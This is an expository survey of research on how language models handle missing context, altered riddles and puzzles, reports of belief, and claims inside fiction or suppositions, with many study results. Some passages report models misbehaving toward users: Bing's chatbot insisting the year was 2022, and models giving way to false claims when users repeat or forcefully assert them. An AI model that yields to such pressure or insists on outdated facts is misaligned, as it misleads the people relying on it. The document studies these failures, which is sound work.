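The title overstates the role of efficiency. Training with only a reward for correct responses also improved abstention in all four models, though it barely shortened their reasoning. The clear effect of adding the efficiency term was shorter reasoning. The training and test questions came from the same benchmarks, and every prompt warned that information might be missing, so it isn't clear how well the improvement would carry over to ordinary conversations.

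### Missing times and places

A missing time or place is easier to overlook than the dog's missing weight, because the question looks complete without it. Under the classification used for the flag example, 529 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions depend on time or some other context. This may partly explain why models did worse on them.

A question without a date, such as "Who is the prime minister?", is usually about the present. But the knowledge in a model's weights ends with its training data, and the model may not know today's date unless the context includes it. A missing country is harder to fill in. Tsvilodub and colleagues note that a person might name the prime minister of their own country, which is often what the questioner wants. A model has no country, so it has to rely on clues about the user's location or ask which country the user means.

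AbstentionBench includes questions whose answers changed after the models' training data ended. On these, the models that were more accurate on answerable questions tended to abstain less. A model that has learned many facts may also have learned many that are now outdated. Without any context, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question in FreshQA, a dataset that includes many changing facts, so it avoided outdated answers but also gave no useful ones.

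A model without search that is asked "Who is the prime minister of Japan?" can name the most recent one it learned about and give the approximate date of that information. This is more useful than abstaining, and it lets the user judge whether someone else is likely to have taken office since.

### Denying what happened after training

A model may also insist that something new doesn't exist. In February 2023, The Verge reported that a user had asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot for showings of *Avatar: The Way of Water*. The film had been in cinemas since December, but the chatbot replied that it wasn't out yet and insisted that the year was still 2022.

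Having no record of something is sometimes good evidence that it doesn't exist. If E means that the thing exists and N means that the model has no record of it, Bayes' rule gives

P(E | N) / P(not E | N) = [P(E) / P(not E)] × [P(N | E) / P(N | not E)]

Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that a particular famous film exists. If it had come out ten years before the end of training, there might be a 2% chance that the model would have no record of it. Having no record then lowers the probability that the film exists to about 2%. If the film would have come out after training ended, the model would have no record of it whether or not it exists, so the missing record leaves the probability at 50%. The user's question is also some evidence that the film exists, since people mostly ask about real films.

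*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests how models respond when the needed context is missing, using the wiki for the game Minecraft. Models could search only pages as they stood on 31 March 2025. The 700 answerable questions concerned facts on those pages, and the 300 unanswerable ones concerned pages that editors created later. One of the unanswerable questions was how many armour points a horse gets from copper horse armour. The answer is four, but the wiki did not document the armour until July 2025.

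Thakur and colleagues print three replies about how many points copper horse armour provides, and these show the main possibilities. Only Gemma 4 31B's reply counts as a correct abstention. It stated that the model's passages listed just leather, iron, gold and diamond armour. Llama 3.3 70B, which had no passages, gave an invented value of eight. Qwen3 32B answered that copper horse armour wasn't a recognised item and would therefore provide zero points.

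Across 27 models, some tested both with and without written reasoning, the average rate of correct abstention was 17.1% without passages and 56.4% when a search supplied five passages. When models could request up to two more searches, the rate fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. The extra searches found more passages about similar things. In one case, a model correctly abstained on a question about an unfamiliar creature, then read a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that.

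Joren and colleagues found that models abstained less often when given passages, while DeclineCraft found that they abstained more often. These results are compatible because Joren's totals include questions that the passages answered, whereas nothing in the DeclineCraft search could answer the 300 questions. A passage listing every known type of horse armour also makes it easier to see that copper armour is not among them.

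Without passages, turning on written reasoning significantly lowered correct abstention in 8 of 13 models and significantly raised it in none. The models mostly switched from admitting uncertainty to denying that the item existed. Thakur and colleagues don't count denials as abstentions, with good reason, because a denial misinforms the user. If denials did count, the finding about reasoning would change, but the findings about retrieval would hold. A player who has just made copper horse armour will recognise the mistake, but another program using the answer may not.

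Nothing in the instructions indicated that the game might contain items newer than the model's knowledge. Thakur and colleagues didn't test whether adding this would reduce denials, though trying it would take little effort.

### When the context is irrelevant

Irrelevant text can make it harder for a model to find the answer in a long document. In *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025) found that performance falls as retrieved contexts get longer and include more irrelevant material. They split the retrieved text into smaller pieces to limit this effect.

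Irrelevant context can also stop a model from correctly answering a question that it answers correctly without context. In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) first asked each model questions without context and kept only the ones it answered correctly. They then repeated those questions alongside irrelevant passages of a similar type, such as passages about other people's occupations for a question about one person's occupation. They instructed the model to combine the passages with its own knowledge and included "unknown" among the answer options.

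The table gives the percentage of "unknown" replies to questions about well-known and obscure people, places and works, from the results that Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) published with a later version:

| Model | Combine both sources | Told to use its own knowledge | Told to state its own knowledge first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 13 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55 | 27 | 2 |
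| Qwen 2 7B | 81 | 42 | 5 |

GPT-4o thus replied "unknown" to half of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple-choice, but luck can't easily explain such a large change. Having the model state its own knowledge first nearly eliminated the "unknown" replies, though the table doesn't show how many of the new answers were correct. The models seem to have treated the passages as the only source they could answer from. The same habit would help with copper horse armour, where the model has no knowledge of its own to ignore.

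Irrelevant text can also affect a model's answer when the context doesn't determine one. In *Failure of contextual invariance in gender inference with large language models* (March 2026), Kumar, Flint and colleagues gave five models sentences with a missing pronoun. In one, a mechanic calls to inform a customer that "he" or "she" has completed the repair. The missing pronoun refers to the mechanic, whose gender the sentence doesn't reveal. The experimenters then added a sentence before it, in which the same mechanic tells the customer that "her" car would be ready in the morning. "Her" refers to the customer, so it gives no evidence of the mechanic's gender.

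After a sentence with a feminine pronoun, all five models chose "she" more often for the other person. Masculine pronouns had a smaller effect in most models. Completely unrelated sentences without pronouns also shifted the answers, but less so in every model except Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the extra sentence mostly eliminated the models' agreement with common stereotypes about the roles.

A simple tendency to repeat the previous pronoun would explain much of this. Kumar and colleagues used a statistical test that allows for this tendency and found that 19% to 52% of the sentence pairs, depending on the model, still showed dependence on the particular context. The share could also vary with the order of the two options. For OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B, it was over a quarter in one order and 3% in the other.

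Either pronoun is acceptable in these sentences, so the study measures instability rather than error. The forced choice between "he" and "she" also removed the best answer, that the gender can't be determined from the sentence. But hiring and medical tools often have to make similar choices, and a developer who tests one only on isolated sentences could badly misjudge its behavior in longer documents.

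### When a guess is the right response

Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues found that large models answered between about a third and three fifths of such questions correctly on three larger datasets. Sometimes the model had already learned the answer in training. In other cases, a partial passage supplied the one fact it lacked, or a yes-or-no question gave it an even chance of guessing correctly.

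Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs c. If p is the probability of being correct, answering is better than abstaining when

p − (1 − p)c > 0, or equivalently p/(1 − p) > c

On the hand-labelled questions with insufficient context, GPT-4o gave 12 correct answers and 8 wrong ones, so guessing was worthwhile if a wrong answer did less than 1.5 times as much harm as a correct answer did good. Claude gave 5 correct and 19 wrong, so its limit was about 0.26 times. These samples are tiny, but they show why one rule can't suit every model. Joren and colleagues got better results by combining a sufficiency check with the model's own confidence estimate and letting the developer choose how sure the model must be before it answers. For Gemma, this raised accuracy on the answered questions by over 10% on one dataset at the strictest settings, compared with using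 confidence alone, but made no difference on another dataset.

The formula doesn't account for how the answer is worded. Wording affects how much harm an error does, because a user can check a guess that the model has marked as its own. If a council report omits the year a bridge opened, a model might answer, "The report doesn't give the year. From general knowledge, I think it was 1932." Unlike a general warning that AI can make mistakes, this answer separates the two sources and shows which part needs checking.

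If the user asks only what the report states, the first sentence is enough. The model can't get the dog's weight from background knowledge, and assuming an average weight could lead to a harmful dose. It can still give a conditional answer by explaining that the prescribed dose is 5 mg multiplied by the dog's weight in kilograms, and then ask for the weight.

Some guesses rest on a good analogy. DeclineCraft includes questions such as whether new copper tools accept an enchantment that iron tools accept, and Thakur and colleagues require the model to abstain because neither its training nor the old pages establish the answer. That rule is sensible for a test of missing knowledge, but a player would probably find it more useful to be told that the model has no information about copper tools, but that iron ones accept the enchantment and copper ones may well do the same.

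## Answers to familiar problems whose wording has been changed

A cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. How is this possible? The usual answer to this riddle is that his horse is named Sunday. If the wording is changed so that he rides out on Monday, there is nothing to explain, because Monday is the day after Sunday. A language model may still answer that the horse is named Sunday.

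The answer to a puzzle depends on the conditions in the prompt, so it is context-dependent however often the training data repeat the original version. A model that gives the original answer to an altered riddle has learned that a certain wording goes with a certain answer, which is true of the original, and applies this to a text that only resembles it. Unlike a passage with a swapped name, the altered riddle doesn't contradict anything the model has learned about the world.

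### Riddles with the trick removed

For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that solving it no longer required a trick. They gave both versions to nine models, ten times each, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. They also had 100 adults, recruited through Princeton University, each answer three original and three altered riddles on paper.

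On average, the models answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, answering 80.5% correctly, compared with 50.5% of the originals. About 91% of the models' errors on altered riddles came from treating the riddle as if it contained a trick when it didn't.

The table also gives the share of original riddles that each model could complete almost word for word. All figures are percentages:

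| Model | Original riddles | Altered riddles | Completed from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0 | 39.3 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 10 |

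The averages don't show how widely the models differed. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the original riddles and worst on the altered ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro beat people on both. So the conclusion that models and people fail in opposite directions doesn't apply to every model.

The fishing riddle shows the error more clearly than the cowboy riddle. In the original, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and take one each, which is possible because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish, so there must be four people, and a model that still answers with three generations is wrong because one fish is left over. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept one answer per riddle, but they found that some riddles had other valid answers and counted those as correct in the figures above. These include the original answer to the altered cowboy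 riddle, because a horse named Sunday can leave on a Monday.

People may have done well on the altered riddles partly because they generally preferred literal answers. But they also adjusted to the question, looking for a trick in 63% of the original riddles and 12% of the altered ones. The models looked for one in 83% and 50%, respectively.

### Recall of the original riddles

To test whether the models had memorised the riddles, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle's words and asked it to continue the text exactly. They scored each continuation from 0 to 1 by its similarity to the real ending, and counted 0.8 or more as near-verbatim. All nine models completed the riddle about an echo, which speaks without a mouth and hears without ears, but there were other riddles that none of them could complete.

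The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 on the original and by 0.76 on the altered version. If a model had a 50% chance on each, this increase would change its chances to about 59% on the original and 43% on the altered version.

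This is good evidence that the models partly retrieved their answers, although it is only a correlation, and famous riddles may differ from obscure ones in other ways. A model that remembers a riddle can still solve the altered version. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed 13 of the 30 riddles almost word for word, yet Gemini solved far more of the altered ones. Models differ in how well they check a remembered answer against the text.

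### Puzzles made trivial

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made 97 well-known puzzles trivial with small edits. In one original puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The question is whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour, and proving that they can't takes some mathematics. The edited version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, and all end up maroon.

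Gemini 1.5 Pro still answered no. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes, but used a long argument about remainders adapted from the original proof. GPT-4o solved 75% of the original puzzles and 20% of the trivial ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 94% and 63%, and o3 solved 88% and 74%.

For 64 of the puzzles, Malek and colleagues also wrote versions with the same logic as the trivial puzzle but a different setting, such as football fans who switch teams instead of chameleons that change colour. Every model did better on these. GPT-4o's score rose from 33% to 52% and o3's from 75% to 80%. The models could therefore follow the logic of at least some puzzles they failed in the familiar wording. Users who ask about a variation on a famous problem may get a better answer if they change the names and the setting.

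Malek and colleagues chose the puzzles in a way that exaggerates both effects. They told the people editing the puzzles to check that large models still gave wrong answers, and otherwise to try another edit. A typical small edit would probably cause fewer wrong answers. The researchers also kept a version with a new setting only if the model that wrote it could solve it, which made those versions easier.

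Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, made 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. The models they tested solved nearly all the originals, but o3 solved only 60% of the altered versions, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 54% and GPT-4o solved 30%. At least one of these puzzles still contains a trick. In it, a dog crosses a river without getting its fur wet, and the official answer is that the dog is bald. Some of the errors may therefore come from the puzzles rather than from the models' memory.

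The lowest scores from 2025 are out of date. Even within these two studies, o3 did far better than GPT-4o, and on the 64 puzzles with alternative settings, o3 did about as well on the trivial versions as on the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 86% on the altered riddles shows that a model can learn the famous answers and still usually avoid misusing them. But newer or larger models don't always do better. On the altered riddles, GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than the older GPT-4.1, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

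### Results with reasoning switched on

Fascendini and colleagues state that no model in the riddle study used extended reasoning, but they describe switching it off only for Qwen and ran the other models with default settings. Google's Gemini Pro models reason by default, which may have helped Gemini 3.1 Pro. Reasoning can't fully explain its performance, because Gemini 2.5 Pro has the same default and solved less than half of the altered riddles.

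*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared the same models with reasoning off and on, using 80 simplified puzzles based on ten well-known ones. In a version of Fibonacci's problem about multiplying rabbits, the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. One reasoning model changed this to "temporarily infertile" and calculated the usual Fibonacci sequence.

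Another language model read the beginning of each response and judged whether it had taken in the puzzle's conditions. Each cell gives the percentage with reasoning off, then on:

| Model | Correct overall | Took in the conditions | Correct among responses that took them in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73 / 53 | 89 / 80 | 80 / 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66 / 66 | 94 / 94 | 70 / 69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68 / 37 | 84 / 96 | 74 / 38 |
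| Qwen3-235B | 65 / 38 | 86 / 97 | 74 / 38 |

Reasoning made three of the four models worse and had almost no effect on Gemini. With reasoning on, the Qwen models recognized the conditions more often but were much less likely to act on them.

Cutting the reasoning short does not always improve accuracy. Jang and colleagues also altered mathematics competition problems. A limit of about 2,000 tokens raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the altered problems from 30% to 51% but lowered it on the originals from 73% to 29%.

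More recent results are also mixed. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) uses physics problems in which a familiar formula stops applying. The standard formula for a pendulum's period, for example, works only for small swings. When the formula didn't apply, Gemma 4 31B's accuracy was 28 percentage points lower with reasoning off and 13 points lower with reasoning on. But reasoning widened the gap for three smaller models. On a separate set of problems adapted from existing benchmarks, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy even with reasoning off, so whether a recent model misapplies a familiar formula depends partly on the problem.

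### A missed change or a suspected misquotation

A model that gives the famous answer may have failed to register the change. It may also have noticed the change and assumed that the user had misquoted the riddle, which can be a reasonable guess. Suppose 99% of people who type something like the cowboy riddle want the original and 1% want a variation. Suppose also that one in 1,000 of those who want the original types "Monday" by mistake, and one in ten of those who want a variation makes that change on purpose. When a model reads "Monday", the odds that it is a mistake are

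(0.99 × 0.001) / (0.01 × 0.1) = 0.99

or about even. The best reply would then be that Monday is simply the day after Sunday, but that if the user meant the version in which the cowboy leaves on Sunday, the horse's name is Sunday. The riddle study gave no credit for such a reply. The prompt demanded one definitive answer, and the analysis left out ambiguous responses, including those that gave several answers.

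Fascendini and colleagues consider a similar objection, that models reasonably expect a trick because most questions that look like riddles have one. They reply that, even so, the models don't evaluate what the question requires. That reply is fair when a model expects a trick because of the format alone, but it doesn't work when a model suspects a misquotation, because the model must then have compared the question with the original.

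If models fail because they suspect the changed wording is a mistake, confirming the wording should fix most of the errors. Yan, Xu and colleagues tested this in *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) with 158 pairs of simple problems in Chinese. In one original, two cars leave cities 300 km apart and drive towards each other, and the question is when they will meet. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet. More than 20 models averaged about 73% on the originals and 21% on the altered problems. Telling the models that the problems were correct and should be taken literally raised the average on the altered problems only to about 26%.

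The instruction raised o1's score from 30% to 41%, but DeepSeek-R1's only from 23% to 26%. It also made some models too literal. Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems fell from 82% to 44%. On problems about whether a game was fair, models often questioned the definition of fairness instead of answering.

Yan and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt as an example. Because the prompt then contains both wordings, a model has little reason to treat the altered one as the user's mistake. Given both this example and the instruction, o1 still solved only 49% of the altered problems. Suspected misquotation therefore explains some of the errors, but probably not most. This test is limited because a model might still treat the altered wording as a mistake despite the assurance that it is correct.

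Mukhopadhyay and colleagues got a similar result with a longer prompt that told models to read the problem twice, make no unstated assumptions and use no memorised solutions. The prompt raised the scores of five small open-weight models by 5 to 10 percentage points, but the best model still solved only 56% of the altered puzzles.

In some cases, a model clearly suspected that the changed wording was a mistake. In one *PHANTOM RECALL* puzzle, three ants on the corners of a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the question is how likely they are to collide. Since they all walk the same way, the probability is zero. One model told the user that it took the phrase to mean "randomly pick a direction" and gave the answer to the original puzzle, three quarters. This was a sensible guess because the wording is so odd.

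In other cases, a model registers the change but still follows the old solution. Malek and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a river-crossing puzzle in which the boat can carry 300 kg. The model correctly added up the weight of the people and supplies to 290 kg and noted that this was within the limit. It then stated that they couldn't all cross at once and planned five crossings. Its answer gave no sign that it suspected a mistake in the question.

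Jang's results suggest that this is common. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B took in the conditions in 96% of its responses, but only 38% of those responses were correct. The 96% figure may be too high, since a response that merely repeats a condition could count as having taken it in. Even so, failing to read the new condition can't explain most of these errors. In many of them, the model stated the condition that ruled out the remembered solution, then seems to have used that solution anyway.

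Outside riddles, a model also has much less reason to suspect a misquotation. When a patient's record differs from a textbook case, it is usually because the patient is different. *MedEinst* (2026) tests diagnosis with cases that contain subtle evidence against the obvious answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than less capable models on the standard cases, but its "bias trap rate" was 60.9%, significantly higher than theirs. Among the models tested, size did not meaningfully correlate with robustness to these changes.

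### Belief bias in syllogisms

People make a related mistake when they judge arguments by whether they believe the conclusion. Psychologists call this belief bias, and they often study it with syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. For example:

1. All mammals breathe air.
2. All dogs breathe air.
3. Therefore, all dogs are mammals.

Every statement here is true, but the argument is invalid because the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. Replacing "dogs" with "lizards" makes this obvious, since the premises stay true but the conclusion becomes false. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) found that both models and people tended to accept invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable.

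The syllogism and the altered riddle can both be answered from the text alone, but an answer learned elsewhere interferes. In the syllogism, the model has learned a fact about the world, that dogs are mammals, whereas the name of the cowboy's horse is only the answer to another riddle. Experimenters can test for both errors by keeping the logic and removing the familiar content. They can use invented words in syllogisms, and a new setting served the same purpose in the chameleon problem.

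Belief bias also makes it less clear how much the riddle study shows about differences between people and models. Everybody knows that dogs are mammals, but few participants seem to have known the riddles. Fascendini and colleagues excluded only 8 of 600 answers because the participant already knew the riddle. Most participants therefore had no remembered answer to mislead them, whereas the models had probably seen many of the riddles repeatedly in training. A fairer comparison would use people who know the originals well, and some of them would probably answer that the horse's name is Sunday.

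## Claims inside fiction, suppositions and reports of belief

A peanut can't fall in love, except in a story. Phrases like "in the story", "suppose that", "Maria believes that" and "in tarot" put a frame around a claim and change what would make an answer correct. Without the frame, the same claim is about the world. Testing whether a model respects a frame therefore takes a pair of questions:

| Frame | Question inside the frame | Question about the world |
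|---|---|---|
| A story about a singing peanut | In the story, is the peanut in love? Yes. | Can a peanut be in love? No. |
| Suppose that the Earth had no moon. | Would there be solar eclipses? No. | Are there solar eclipses? Yes. |
| Maria believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. | Does Maria believe that Sydney is the capital? Yes. | Is Sydney the capital? No, Canberra is. |
| Tarot | In tarot, does the Death card stand for change? Usually, yes. | Does drawing the card make a change more likely? No. |

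A model will fail the questions in the middle column if it always answers about the real world, and those in the right column if it treats every framed claim as a fact.

Truth in a story depends on the text and, as Lewis argued, on a background that fills its gaps. A supposition also keeps most facts about the world fixed, but how much it changes depends on its wording. The philosopher Ernest Adams showed this with two sentences about President Kennedy. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody certainly shot him. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have" is probably false, because it is about what would have happened if history had gone differently.

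Reports of belief support fewer conclusions. If Maria believes that Sydney is Australia's capital, it doesn't follow that she believes the country's parliament sits there, even though it sits in the capital, since she may never have thought about it. Claims "in tarot" depend on the practice's conventions, so a model needs information about what tarot readers take the cards to mean.

Stating a claim's frame, meaning the story, supposition or person's belief it belongs to, makes the claim less dependent on context, as adding a date does. But people tend to state the frame only once, and the model has to keep applying it to the claims that follow.

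### Confirming what a user believes

KaBLE, short for Knowledge and Belief Evaluation, is a test of whether models can separate what someone believes from what is true. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, in *Belief in the Machine*, introduced it in 2024. It puts 1,000 statements, half of them true and half false, into 13 templates. These are some of the templates, lightly shortened, with p standing for the statement:

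| Prompt | Accepted answer when p is false |
|---|---|
| Is it true that p? | No, or undeterminable |
| I believe that p. Is it true that p? | No, or undeterminable |
| I believe that p. Do I believe that p? | Yes |
| James believes that p. Does James believe that p? | Yes |
| James believes that p, but Mary doesn't. Does James believe it? | Yes |
| James knows that Mary knows that p. Is it true that p? | No fixed answer |

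The last prompt has no fixed answer because nobody can know something false, so the prompt itself must contain a mistake.

In the original results, models confirmed 92.1% of users' true beliefs but only 54.4% of their false ones. The models did better with false beliefs held by James or Mary, confirming 80.7%.

A later version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 and covered 24 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek R1. The publisher's summary, in Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion*, compares GPT-4o and later models with earlier ones. The newer models were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, and the older models were 38.6% less likely. When the belief was someone else's, the drop was 15.5% for older models and only 1.6% for newer ones.

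When asked only what the user believed, the models corrected the user's false beliefs. Scimex's introduction reports nearly the opposite, that the models "failed to correct" them.

James Zou, who led the research, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that they believe humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction they believe people use. ChatGPT explains that this is a myth and asks for more context, although the correct answer is 10%.

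One objection to KaBLE is that "Do I believe that p?" is a strange question to ask right after saying "I believe that p." A model might reasonably take it to mean "Am I right to believe that p?" In ordinary conversation, "I believe the shop closes at six" is usually a cautious claim about the shop, and the useful reply is about its opening hours. "Does James believe that p?" is hard to read this way, which may be why models did better on questions about James's beliefs.

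Later evidence supports this explanation. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, tested ten open-weight models on the same statements with 18 ways of expressing a belief. On average, the models confirmed true beliefs more often than false ones, by 28 percentage points with "I believe" and by 50 with "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", they confirmed the doubt 14 points more often when the claim was false. This pattern would be expected if the models were judging whether the user was right, since a user who doubts a false claim is right.

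The models' written reasoning often showed the same confusion. One user supposed that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to free the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B correctly replied that it was Urban II and that the rulers were Muslim, but then answered no to "Do I suppose that?" In a sample of responses to false claims, 25% of those that mainly checked the facts were right, compared with 76% of the rest.

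Adding a reminder that the job was to answer a question about the user's belief, not to check facts, raised accuracy on false beliefs from 48% to 81%, averaged over four common wordings. A reminder to check the facts first lowered it to 37%. The table shows the effect of the first reminder for "I believe", in percent:

| Model | True beliefs | False beliefs | False beliefs, told not to check facts |
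|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 85 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 51 | 92 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 92 | 35 | 87 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94 | 33 | 96 |

Most of these models can report someone's false belief, but some do so only when the prompt makes the task very clear. Newer models didn't always do better, since the Qwen models are from 2026 and the other two families are older. Nguyen and Salim didn't test any closed models, so the latest versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini may do better.

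### How the wording of a belief affects its acceptance

Confirming that a user believes something is different from accepting it as true. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) measured how the way a user expresses a false claim affects how often models accept it. They took 3,458 facts, replaced each answer with a wrong one, and wrote every false claim in 19 ways. They tested 18 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 1 to 30 billion parameters.

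After a claim such as "The capital of France is London", each model had to answer whether Paris was the capital and, separately, whether London was. It counted as accepting the claim only if it answered no for Paris and yes for London. The researchers kept only facts that the model got right without the claim. Their context-following rate left out answers that matched neither the claim nor the original fact.

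Four wordings stood out across the models:

| What varied | Example | Acceptance compared with other wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Form | "Remember that London is the capital of France." | Higher |
| Source | "According to Wikipedia, the capital of France is London." | Higher |
| Certainty | "The capital of France might be London." | Lower |
| Tone | "Just accept the goddamn truth that London is the capital of France!" | Higher |

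The paper's summary figure also lists formal language as more persuasive and reports of someone else's belief as less persuasive, but neither appears in the results section.

Some of these effects are reasonable, since an encyclopedia is usually a good source and "might" signals that the speaker isn't sure. But an order or an outburst is no evidence about France. The statistical test compared how the wordings ranked, so it doesn't show how large the differences were.

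Accepting the claim wasn't always a mistake. One of the 19 wordings was "Suppose London is the capital of France." If the next question is whether London is the capital, "yes" may be correct within the supposition. The study counts that answer the same as accepting a plain falsehood, so its acceptance rates can't be read as error rates.

Larger Llama and Gemma models accepted fewer of the claims than smaller ones did, and most instruction-trained models accepted fewer than their base versions. Qwen3 models accepted many claims at every size.

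Repetition can also lead a model to accept a false claim. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study of seven models in which users kept insisting on a falsehood, such as that a square has five sides. Depending on the model, 0.08% to 12.3% of responses affirmed the falsehood, and some models switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting it.

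### When a story makes an odd event plausible

A frame also changes which words a reader expects next. In 2006, the psycholinguists Mante Nieuwland and Jos van Berkum played Dutch listeners a story about a peanut that sings about an almond it has just met. They measured the N400, an electrical brain response that is usually larger when a word fits poorly with what came before. At the end of the story, "The peanut was salted" produced a larger N400 than "The peanut was in love", although real peanuts are often salted and never in love. Researchers use the term context-dependent plausibility for cases where the surrounding text makes an event more or less believable.

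Liu, Oh and Demberg (2026), in *Unpredictable But Expected*, checked for a similar effect in four small language models, two versions each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They used the probability a model gives to a word as a measure of the event's plausibility. Without any special context, all four models always gave a higher probability to the ordinary event, such as digging a hole with a shovel instead of a fork.

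The researchers then added a context that makes odd events more likely and checked whether the probability of the odd word rose. When the context described Mary as a surprising person who never does things the way you'd expect, the probability rose in 77% to 85% of cases, depending on the model. When Mary was telling a friend what she dreamt, it rose in only 46% to 67%. Random changes would raise it about half the time, so the weakest model showed no sign of adjusting to dreams. The percentages are consistent with only 13 examples for the surprising person and 24 for the dream, so small differences between models mean little.

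These contexts are also harder than the peanut story, which points directly to love. Mary's surprising personality suggests that she will use something unusual, but it could be a fork, a teaspoon or a dinner plate. "Shovel" can reasonably remain the most likely single word even if she probably won't use one, and it generally did in the models Liu and colleagues tested. Dreams are an even weaker clue, because people also dream about ordinary things.

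However, models had trouble with dreams even when they could reason about them. In a separate experiment with GPT-5 and two larger Qwen models, the researchers examined summaries of the models' reasoning about odd events. The models concluded that the event didn't fit the context in 8% of cases involving a surprising person and 57% of those involving a dream. One of the odd events was putting fresh meat in a closet, which could easily happen in a dream.

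### What developers want models to do

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Its honesty rules cover sincere assertions, which are statements that Claude presents as true in its own voice. Claude isn't lying if it plays a role the user has set up, argues one side of a debate on request, or answers within a framework that is clear from the context. It can therefore explain what the Death card means in tarot without adding that tarot doesn't predict the future. Anthropic calls non-sincere statements "performative assertions", and *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* (thezvi) gives the examples of playing devil's advocate and playing another character.

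OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its "formal framework for model behavior". The 2025 Model Spec instructs models not to mislead users but makes exceptions for role-play that users request and for questions about fictional worlds. If a user asks who Santa's reindeer are, the model should name them without adding that Santa isn't real.

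The two companies want much the same thing on these points. If every sentence had to be literally true, a model couldn't write a novel, and its answers to questions about tarot would be tedious.

A frame such as fiction changes what counts as true, but it doesn't change what someone can do with the answer. A working recipe for poison is just as dangerous when a character in a novel recites it. Anthropic therefore asks Claude to weigh the value of creative work against the possibility that someone is using it as a pretext to get harmful information.

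These rules assume that a model can tell a sincere statement from other uses of the same words. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this with sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The sentence could be true, but it is absurd to assert, because asserting that it is raining implies that you believe it. The philosopher G. E. Moore discussed this puzzle in 1942. The absurdity disappears if someone reads "It is raining" from a worksheet and then adds that they don't believe it.

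The experimenters asked 12 models whether such statements made sense. The models accepted the statements more often when the speaker was reading the first half aloud than when the speaker was asserting them, by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without. The reading context raised acceptance of ordinary sentences by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without, so most of the effect came from the difference between reading and asserting.

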